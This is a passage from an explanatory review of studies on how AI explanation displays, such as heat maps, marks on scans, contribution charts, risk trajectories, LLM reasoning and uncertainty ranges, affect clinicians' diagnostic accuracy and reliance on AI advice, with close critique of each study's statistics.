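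3. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid over the image and colours the squares with the highest totals red.

The map therefore shows which parts of the image raised the score, and these may not be where the disease is. If many of the training X-rays of collapsed lungs came from patients who already had a chest drain, the model may learn to recognise the drain, and the map will then be red there. Even when the model relies on the right area, the squares are large, so a small nodule can sit inside a red patch several times its size. Software also often scales the colours so that the square with the highest value is always red, even when the model gives the disease a low probability.

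Other coloured overlays look similar but mean something different, so a radiologist can't tell from the colours alone which kind of map is on the screen. For example, RSNA's *AI improves lung cancer detection* shows a chest X-ray map that changes from blue to red as the probability of a nodule rises.

To find reference images, the software searches a library of past cases. It can pick images with the same diagnosis as the AI's answer, or images whose features most resemble those in the patient's scan. Images chosen by diagnosis give the doctor something to compare with the scan, but they don't show how the model reached its answer.

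### Text, scores and overlays compared

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces on lung nodule and mass*, compared three displays of the same commercial AI. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, looked for nodules and masses in 140 chest X-rays. Tissue samples had confirmed a nodule in 81 cases, and CT scans had confirmed that the other 59 were normal. The radiologists read the X-rays in sessions four weeks apart, each with either no AI or one of the three displays.

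| Display | AUC | P value compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | – |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only text alone clearly improved performance, yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with all three elements.

There is only weak evidence that the confidence score and the overlay cancelled out the benefit of the text. Text alone raised the AUC by 0.05, and adding a score left it 0.05 below the level without AI. These changes are the same size but have very different P values, so the estimate for the score display is much less certain. Its P value implies a 95% confidence interval for the change of roughly −0.2 to +0.1, so the display could have lowered the AUC substantially or raised it more than text alone did. The P values also compare each display with no AI rather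 than with the text display.

The experiment's conditions may also have favoured text. Tang and colleagues limited viewing to 25 seconds per image, which left little time to study a score and an overlay. They tested only one vendor's design at one hospital. The study is good evidence that a plain text finding can help and that a hospital shouldn't assume a fuller display is better, but it can't support a general rule against scores or overlays.

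Later work supports the finding that doctors are poor judges of which display helps them. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) found that the type of explanation changed how well physicians diagnosed chest X-rays, but found no evidence that it changed their confidence in their diagnoses or how useful they thought the AI was. Preferences also differ between professions. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heat map, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to switch the heat map on and off over the original image, and warned against filling the screen with information.

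Later experiments are less consistent about whether a mark adds anything to a text finding.

### Marks on correct and incorrect advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of marks on X-rays shown with advice that was always correct. The participants were radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each participant saw eight cases with a short patient description, an X-ray, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers varied whether an annotation marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and whether the advice was presented as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. They excluded two cases from the analysis, one because the patient was healthy and there was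 nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault had removed the annotation.

Annotations improved accuracy by 5.7% among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4% among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The radiologists' result doesn't rule out a benefit, because they were already close to maximum accuracy on most cases and the annotation seemed to help them on the hardest one.

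Annotations may help less when the advice is labelled as AI than when it is labelled as human. In the analysis of all participants, an annotation multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as AI. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 0.57 runs from 0.27 to 1.20.

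A more serious limitation is that when all the advice is correct, anything that makes doctors follow it more readily will look helpful. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and annotations raise doctors' accuracy on those by 5.7 percentage points, which gives about 4.5 more correct diagnoses. The gain disappears if the annotations also lower accuracy on the other 20 cases by 23 points. If the AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, the gain is larger than any possible loss on the other five, assuming every mistake is equally bad.

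Wrong advice can lower accuracy by more than 23 points, with or without marks. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians each received six correct and two incorrect pieces of advice on chest X-rays. Accuracy was about 40 points lower with incorrect advice than with correct advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among internal and emergency physicians. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases with incorrect advice. The experiment did not include readings without advice for comparison.

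Whether a mark makes wrong advice more persuasive probably depends on where it falls. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that explanations helped when they and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, and did harm when only one was right. If an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, a heat map that highlights the patient's shoulder gives the doctor a reason to doubt the answer, while one that highlights a plausible patch of lung makes the answer more convincing. If the diagnosis is correct but the map highlights the wrong place, the doctor may reject the diagnosis.

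*Care to Explain?* suggests that doctors trust marks more than they should. In the study, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or example images from other patients. Prinster and colleagues found that physicians trusted the boxed advice more, whether or not it was correct.

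Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* reports that the boxes in that experiment also fitted the abnormality more tightly when the AI's stated confidence was 80% to 94% than when it was 65% to 79%. A commercial product may not work this way, so a doctor could be wrong to take a tight box as a sign of certainty.

AuntMinnie's *AI model can help diagnose pediatric buckle fractures* describes the same risk in a 2021 study of children's wrist X-rays. The AI's red boxes helped trainee doctors reach 93% accuracy overall. But on several X-rays without a fracture, which every trainee had read correctly alone, only half of the trainees were still correct after the AI wrongly reported a fracture.

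### Checking the AI against example images

Example images could help a doctor check the AI's diagnosis instead of just making it look convincing. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed show the same condition. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the doctor sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs and can compare them with the patient's.

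The researchers recruited 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians online. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options, with three X-rays in each of four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a heat map they could choose to open, and the diagnosis with four example images. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. The table gives the physicians' accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, and its last column combines the other two in the same two-to-one proportion.

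| Display | AI correct | AI incorrect | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% (33 to 58) | 24% (10 to 39) | 38% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% (51 to 76) | 27% (13 to 42) | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% (52 to 77) | 25% (11 to 39) | 52% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% (57 to 81) | 27% (12 to 43) | 55% |

In the study by Solomon and colleagues, accuracy across all cases was about 55% with example images, three points higher than with the diagnosis alone. The intervals are far too wide to establish that the examples caused this difference. They report that example images gave the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was correct. The heat map added almost nothing, although some participants may never have opened it.

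When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about 25% in every condition. Solomon and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise instead. But these X-rays were so hard that physicians got only 24% right without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Many may have replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer, which would not have changed their accuracy.

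The experiment's results for smaller groups are even less certain. When physicians had low confidence in their answers, about 30% of those answers were right with example images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heat map. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the low-confidence answers in each condition may come from different kinds of cases. Radiologists were about 20 percentage points less accurate than other physicians when they had a heat map and the AI was correct. This could mean that heat maps distract experts, but the result is based on only about 50 readings by radiologists.

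The display is also biased toward the AI's suggestion, because it shows only examples of that disease. If two diseases look alike, a doctor who compares the patient with four examples of one of them may find enough similarities to agree with the AI. Adding examples of the second most likely diagnosis would make the comparison fairer, but Solomon and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which elements doctors follow

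Researchers would ideally learn which part of a display influences doctors by varying one part at a time, but this takes many readings from busy specialists. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, tried to avoid needing so many readings by reanalysing an existing experiment with BiTNet, a Thai tool for ultrasound images of the liver and bile ducts. BiTNet shows its main diagnosis, a confidence score, a Grad-CAM heat map, the three most likely diagnoses and an estimate of the angle from which the image was taken.

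Eleven doctors, from general practitioners to specialist radiologists, had diagnosed 150 images with and without the tool, four weeks apart. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.3 times as high with the tool. To separate the effects of the tool's elements, Wiratchawa and colleagues used only the readings with AI and examined when doctors gave the same answer as BiTNet.

| Element | Comparison | Odds ratio for agreeing with the AI | 95% interval |
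|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Above 50% vs 50% or less | 2.93 | 2.27 to 3.78 |
| Heat map | Correct area vs incorrect | 12.98 | Misprinted |
| Heat map | Partly correct area vs incorrect | 1.45 | 1.02 to 2.06 |
| Viewing angle | Correct vs incorrect | 1.35 | 1.08 to 1.69 |

The largest estimate, 12.98 for the correct heat map, is the least reliable. Its printed interval runs from 2.91 to 3.78, which is impossible because it doesn't contain the estimate. The upper limit is identical to the one for the confidence score, so it is probably a copying error. If the lower limit is right, the upper one should be about 58.

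The definition of a correct heat map may explain this uncertainty. The overlap between the map and the true area had to exceed 80% of the area the two covered together. A map that covered the whole true area but was 30% larger would score 1/1.3, or 77%, and miss the cut-off. Few maps are likely to have met such a strict standard.

Wiratchawa and colleagues conclude that the confidence score had the greatest influence because it had the smallest P value. But a P value reflects the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the effect's size. The interviews were also inconclusive, as five doctors said they looked at the heat map first and four said they started with the confidence score.

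A more basic problem with the analysis is that the elements were not assigned at random. BiTNet is probably more confident, and its heat map more accurate, when an image is clear. Doctors also tend to get clear images right, so they would often agree with BiTNet on these even if they looked only at the ultrasound. Comparing BiTNet's answers with the same doctors' readings without the tool could have tested this. If those readings already agreed more often with BiTNet's high-confidence answers, the score can't fully explain the agreement.

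The study does use those readings to measure the effect of the whole tool, and this result is more convincing. When BiTNet's main diagnosis was wrong, the odds that a doctor would give the same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high with the tool as without it (95% interval 2.4 to 6.2). More experienced doctors were not clearly less likely to make this error. One doctor wanted to remove the list of three diagnoses because it made doctors hesitate.

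The ISRCTN trial registry entry *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026) describes a University of Oxford study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed possible wrist fractures alone and could then revise their answers after seeing the AI's output. For some cases they saw only a diagnostic label, and for others a report with the label, the AI's confidence, feedback on image quality and a heat map. The researchers finished collecting data on 26 February 2026, but the registry still listed no results in July.

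When the results appear, they will give only limited evidence about the effect of each element, because the fuller display adds three at once. Each X-ray also has the same display for every clinician, so one display may end up with harder cases, although the clinicians' first answers will help to correct for that. The contents of the simpler display are also unclear. The original registry entry listed a heat map in both displays, but an update in March, after the last clinician had taken part, listed it only in the fuller one.

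### How marks change where radiologists look

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where a reader looks, so it can measure whether a mark draws attention to a lesion or away from the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked 12 breast radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows the marks, with diamonds for calcium deposits, circles for soft-tissue lesions, and red numbers for the highest scores. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it.

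*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes. The gaze results come from the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked a lesion.

| Effect of marks | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Time before first looking at the lesion | No clear change (3.4 s to 3.8 s) | 1.3 s shorter |
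| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s to 5.4 s | 1.3 s longer |
| Area viewed | 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | 10.5 points more of the lungs |
| Reading time | No clear change (29.4 s to 30.8 s) | 4.9 s longer |

In both studies, radiologists spent longer on the lesion when they had marks. With marks, they looked at less of the breast in one study but more of the lungs in the other, and the order of the sessions may explain part of this difference. Matsumoto's radiologists always read the lung images with boxes first, so they may have searched more slowly and widely because the images and the task were new.

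Individual readers can also respond differently from the average. One of Matsumoto's radiologists found 8 of 12 lesions in the session without boxes, but only 2 of the same 12 when the AI boxed other patients' lesions and left these unmarked. The other two found slightly more of these lesions in the session with boxes. This is only an example, with three readers and 12 images, but a product could raise average accuracy while making one doctor dangerously dependent on its marks.

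The mammography pilot described earlier, in which readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed, also recorded eye movements. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these cancers with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. The breast radiologist Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the readers' visual search narrowed. But the drop in fixations, about 6%, seems too small to account for so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

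The same readers became more accurate on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them with the AI, up from 21% without it. One explanation is that low scores beside the marks reassured the readers. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without the AI, and two did with it. But the readers always used the AI in the second round, so they may also have changed their approach for other reasons.

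Marks may affect trainees' search habits even after they are removed. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tracked the gaze of six trainees and six experts as they read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after using an AI that showed marks and confidence scores. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and recorded the order in which each reader looked at the squares. They compared these sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into another, and treated similar sequences as a sign of a systematic search. The trainees became less systematic with the AI and remained so afterwards, while the experts hardly changed. Trainees learn to search every part of an X-ray in a fixed order so that they don't miss what they aren't looking for, and an AI's marks give them a reason to skip that routine. However, a less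 regular search isn't necessarily worse, and fatigue could also have affected the final readings.

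## Contributing factors, risk trends and written reasoning

A mark on a scan shows where a model found something suspicious. Three other common displays give reasons for the estimate. A contribution chart lists the facts about the patient that raised or lowered the estimate. A risk trajectory shows how the estimate has changed over hours, days or visits. Written reasoning is an argument in ordinary sentences, usually produced by a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

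A chart might show 8 percentage points of Anna's 20% risk of a lung clot coming from her recent surgery. A graph of the estimate over time might show it rising from 6% that morning, and a written argument might give reasons why a clot fits her symptoms better than pneumonia does.

### How a contribution chart divides up a risk

To keep the sums short, suppose Anna's model uses only two facts, her recent surgery and her low oxygen level.

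| Recent surgery | Low oxygen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 6% |
| No | Yes | 8% |
| Yes (Anna) | Yes (Anna) | 20% |

Anna's estimate is 18 points higher than that of a patient with neither surgery nor low oxygen. A method called Occlusion-1 explains the gap by removing one fact at a time and measuring how far the estimate falls. Removing only the surgery lowers it from 20% to 8%, so surgery gets 12 points. Removing only the low oxygen lowers it to 6%, so low oxygen gets 14. These add up to 26 points instead of 18 because each includes all the extra risk that appears only when the two facts occur together.

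SHAP, a more widely used method, adds the facts in every possible order and averages each fact's effect. Surgery adds 4 points if it comes first (2% to 6%) and 12 if it comes second (8% to 20%), so it gets 8. Low oxygen adds 6 or 14, so it gets 10. The total is now 18. Both methods describe the same model correctly, but a doctor could see 12 or 8 points next to "surgery", depending on which method the designer chose.

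Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, applied both methods to QCancer, the cancer risk calculator. One of their invented patients is Joyce, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach at 31.9%. With Occlusion-1, the contributions are:

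- difficulty swallowing, +30.8 points;
- age, +28.7;
- indigestion, +22.1;
- heavy smoking, +17.7;
- loss of appetite, +11.3;
- a BMI of 30.6, −2.2.

The contributions add up to 108 points, more than three times the patient's 31.9% risk. The first also appears in the display as having "increased this risk by 30.793%". A doctor could easily take this to mean that the swallowing symptom accounts for about a third of her risk, but without it her estimate would be only 1.1%.

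A factor's contribution to the estimate also doesn't measure its effect on the patient's risk of cancer. Difficulty swallowing contributes the most, but it would be an effect of a tumour, so relieving it wouldn't make cancer less likely. Joyce's high BMI lowers her estimate, probably because these cancers often make people lose weight, but gaining weight wouldn't protect her. Smoking does cause these cancers, but the 17.7 points don't measure how much Joyce would benefit from quitting. They compare her with someone who doesn't smoke, and she can't undo the years she has smoked.

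### Reading the chart without understanding it

Rago and colleagues showed explanations like these to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, but no practising clinicians. Each participant saw SHAP charts, along with Occlusion-1 figures shown as either a chart or text.

The students were good at finding the most important factor, and 86% named it correctly at least three times out of four. They were much worse at saying what the percentages meant. Given four definitions, a typical student had about a 39% chance of picking the right one for Occlusion-1 and 24% for SHAP, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference between the methods could be due to chance. One of the wrong options was that a percentage is the portion of the risk associated with that factor, and Joyce's figures are easy to misread in the same way. Yet the students rated their own understanding between 6 and 7 out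 of 10.

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public found Occlusion-1 figures clearer as text than as a chart, but the students rated the two about equally. None of the participants had to make a decision about a patient. Rago and colleagues also describe earlier work by Pálfi and colleagues, in which a chart of QCancer's weights did not make GPs trust the calculator more or use its advice more.

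### Risk over time

Two patients can both have a 30% risk today even though one was at 10% last month and the other at 60%. Showing how each patient's risk has changed makes this difference visible, which may affect how soon a doctor wants to see each of them again. But many models already use earlier results to calculate the current estimate. With these models, a doctor who mentally raises the 30% because the risk has been rising counts the trend twice. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment similarly double counted information that both they and the AI had seen.

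AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, uses such a model to estimate the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. The screen shows the risk at each visit, a list of the most important factors, a comparison with other patients and a summary written by an LLM. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested it with 16 doctors, nurses and medical students. Each assessed five real patients with AICare and five with only a plain summary of the records. The order varied between participants.

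| Measure | Group (number) | Without AI | With AICare | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All (8) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| | Senior (5) | 56% | 80% | 0.25 |
| | Junior (3) | 73% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Time per patient | All (12) | 113 s | 118 s | 0.77 |
| | Senior (9) | 114 s | 132 s | 0.26 |
| | Junior (3) | 111 s | 75 s | 0.13 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | All (16) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| | Senior (9) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
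| | Junior (7) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.07 |

Participants' confidence clearly rose, and they found the work less demanding. The evidence on accuracy is too limited to support firm conclusions. Participants overall gave four more correct answers out of 40, while the juniors gave two fewer out of 15. It would be worrying if junior clinicians became more confident and less accurate, but three juniors are too few to establish that.

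The split by experience is unclear. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience, but they list only one such participant at the hospital where they measured accuracy, while their results table includes three juniors.

Screen recordings suggest why the seniors were slower with AICare. They inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors. Zhu and colleagues think the seniors were testing the model's logic while the juniors used the display to organise their own thinking. That's plausible, though the comparison again rests on three juniors. Participants rated the trajectory as the most useful part of the screen, but several complained that it became messy or overwhelming when multiple test results were drawn on top.

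Everyone who saw AICare's risk estimate also saw the risk trajectory, the contributing factors and the written summary, so the study can't show whether the estimate alone would have had the same effect.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did vary the explanation separately. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, in one of three forms:

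- **Plain answer.** One diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words.
- **List.** Five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, each with a short justification, in about 209 words.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** One diagnosis with a detailed argument for it, in about 189 words.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong advice followed |
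|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List | 30 | 65% for its first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Step-by-step reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy by 7.2 points over the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2) and by 9.7 points over the list (3.2 to 16.3). These gains are in percentage points, although the paper's summary gives them as percentages, so a gain of 12.2 means about 12 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

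The last column shows that radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about as often when they saw detailed reasoning as when they saw a plain answer. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice more often when they saw a list of five options, perhaps because they felt the right one must be among them. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format.

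A simpler explanation is that the advice was more accurate. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 correct cases to 16. One extra correct case could raise the score of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage over the plain answer.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the advice and still found that reasoning did better. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 90% with the plain answer, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, and they found no significant benefit from reasoning. This check isn't decisive either, because the remaining cases were easy, with 78% correct even without AI, which left less room for any format to help.

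The experiment therefore supports asking an LLM to reason before it answers. It's weaker evidence for making doctors read the reasoning, because no group saw the step-by-step version's answers without the reasoning.

Citations may make written advice more persuasive than its quality justifies. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with an LLM. Physicians who were wrong switched to a correct LLM answer 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time when it had one. Physicians who were right resisted a wrong LLM answer 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

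### Reasons that change the plan

Clinicians can also use an AI's reasons without deciding whether the AI is right. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients with sepsis. Each doctor had AI information for three of the four patients. This information was drawn from similar past patients and included those patients' outcomes and treatment, and how the current patient was unusual.

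Merely mentioning a treatment strongly affected doctors' decisions. One patient, called Richard in the study, had received a lot of fluid and was needing more oxygen. All the AI displays for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

Doctors also responded to information about what was unusual about a patient, but did not visibly respond to a list of features the patient shared with similar patients. For a patient called Deborah, the display flagged an old heart valve problem, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence, decided that her heart could cope with more fluid, and gave it. Although the flag suggested caution, it helped them reach a bolder decision by prompting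 them to investigate.

Some displays showed how patients' risk differed by treatment, but again, the treatment may not have caused the difference. One doctor chose diuretics for Richard because similar patients who got them had done better. But doctors may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering. For Deborah and another patient, the displays favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure, perhaps because patients who get neither are already less ill. Many doctors rejected this advice, and one then worked out a possible diagnosis that justified the drugs.

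The study shows what changed doctors' thinking, but it didn't measure whether their decisions were any better.

### Can explanations help clinicians catch errors?

One common argument for showing reasons is safety. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA's guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The argument needs five things to be true:

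1. The explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.
2. When the answer is wrong, something in the explanation looks wrong.
3. Clinicians read the explanation and understand it.
4. They notice the flaw and start to doubt the answer.
5. They then reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Contribution charts reflect the model fairly well because software calculates them from the model itself. An LLM's written reasoning is less reliable. It is more text from the same system, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that such explanations can differ from how a model reached its decision. In AICare, the LLM that writes the summary didn't make the prediction. One senior doctor saw it cite digestive disease as a factor when the patient's value for that item was zero.

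An explanation can help doctors catch a wrong answer only if the explanation looks wrong too, and it may not when the model is missing information. If Anna never took her blood thinners and the model doesn't know, every factor on her chart can be sensible while the estimate is too low. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's reasoning was flawed every time its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, so the condition held there. But the reasoning was also flawed in some cases where the diagnosis was right, so a doctor who rejected every flawed argument would have rejected some correct diagnoses.

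The medical students' trouble with QCancer's percentages suggests that clinicians may also struggle to understand explanations, and image explanations can be just as confusing. Sarah Jabbour, who led the main experiment on this question, told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

Experts are sometimes good at noticing flaws in an AI's output. A chief physician distrusted AICare when it gave weight to a kidney marker that didn't fit conventional knowledge, and the intensive care doctors rejected treatment plans that made no sense to them. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment seem to have been less critical. When a step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% if it didn't. They may have known the answer already, but there's no sign that bad reasoning made them less likely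 to follow the diagnosis.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians reject wrong AI predictions. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation.

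Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the harm.

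The test favoured the maps in one respect, because the researchers had built in errors that the maps could expose. Some maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. But clinicians had to work out that colour on the bones meant the model was using the patient's age, and they could easily have assumed the map was just imprecise. A plain sentence such as "this estimate is high mainly because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

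Later tests of written explanations haven't supported the argument either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advice, participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Experience may help people resist wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which LLM explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But physicians can still fail to act on evidence against an AI. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors misjudged an invented drug even though they saw every patient's outcome.

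However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Other positive results don't address whether explanations help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, used only cases where the advice was correct. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

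### When an explanation puts clinicians off good advice

The argument's last step also requires clinicians to keep accepting correct advice, and explanations can make them less likely to do so. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor in Britain to judge fetal age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, which matched parts of the scan to similar parts of older scans.

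The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The estimate clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and then only to 88.5% with a heat map.

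The average in the ultrasound study hides large differences between clinicians. With the explanation, error fell for six of the ten, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. One of those four, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far below the clinicians' unaided average, so ignoring its estimates was usually a mistake.

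Confidence rose slightly at each stage, but explanations had no clear effect on trust, on how closely the clinicians followed the model or on time per image (17 seconds without explanations and 20 with them). The clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but they gave that opinion only after the final stage. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use those facts to decide who should see the explanations. It could make them optional, but the clinicians who most need to check the AI might not open them.

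## Showing how uncertain an estimate is

A list of reasons shows where an estimate came from, but not how far off it might be. Suppose two models both give a woman a 31% chance of moderate or severe sleep apnoea, but one display adds a range of 29% to 33% and the other a range of 5% to 95%.

The 31% is the estimated chance that the woman has apnoea, and the range shows how uncertain that estimate is. With the narrow range, her doctor can be fairly confident that about 31 of 100 similar patients have apnoea, but still can't tell whether she is one of them. With the wide range, the number could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

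If the doctor has to decide immediately, the range may not matter. For example, if the threshold for ordering a sleep study is 20% and the average risk is 31%, the study is worthwhile whether the range is narrow or wide. This is because the study's expected benefit rises in a straight line with the risk, so it depends only on the average risk. The range matters more when the doctor can find out more before deciding. A second opinion or another measurement could easily push a poorly supported estimate of 31% below the threshold, and the doctor's own judgement should count for more against such an estimate.

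### Where the uncertainty comes from

One source of uncertainty is a lack of data. If 620 of 2,000 similar past patients had the condition, the share is 31% and the 95% interval is about 29% to 33%. If 4 of 13 did, the share is also 31%, but the interval is about 13% to 58%.

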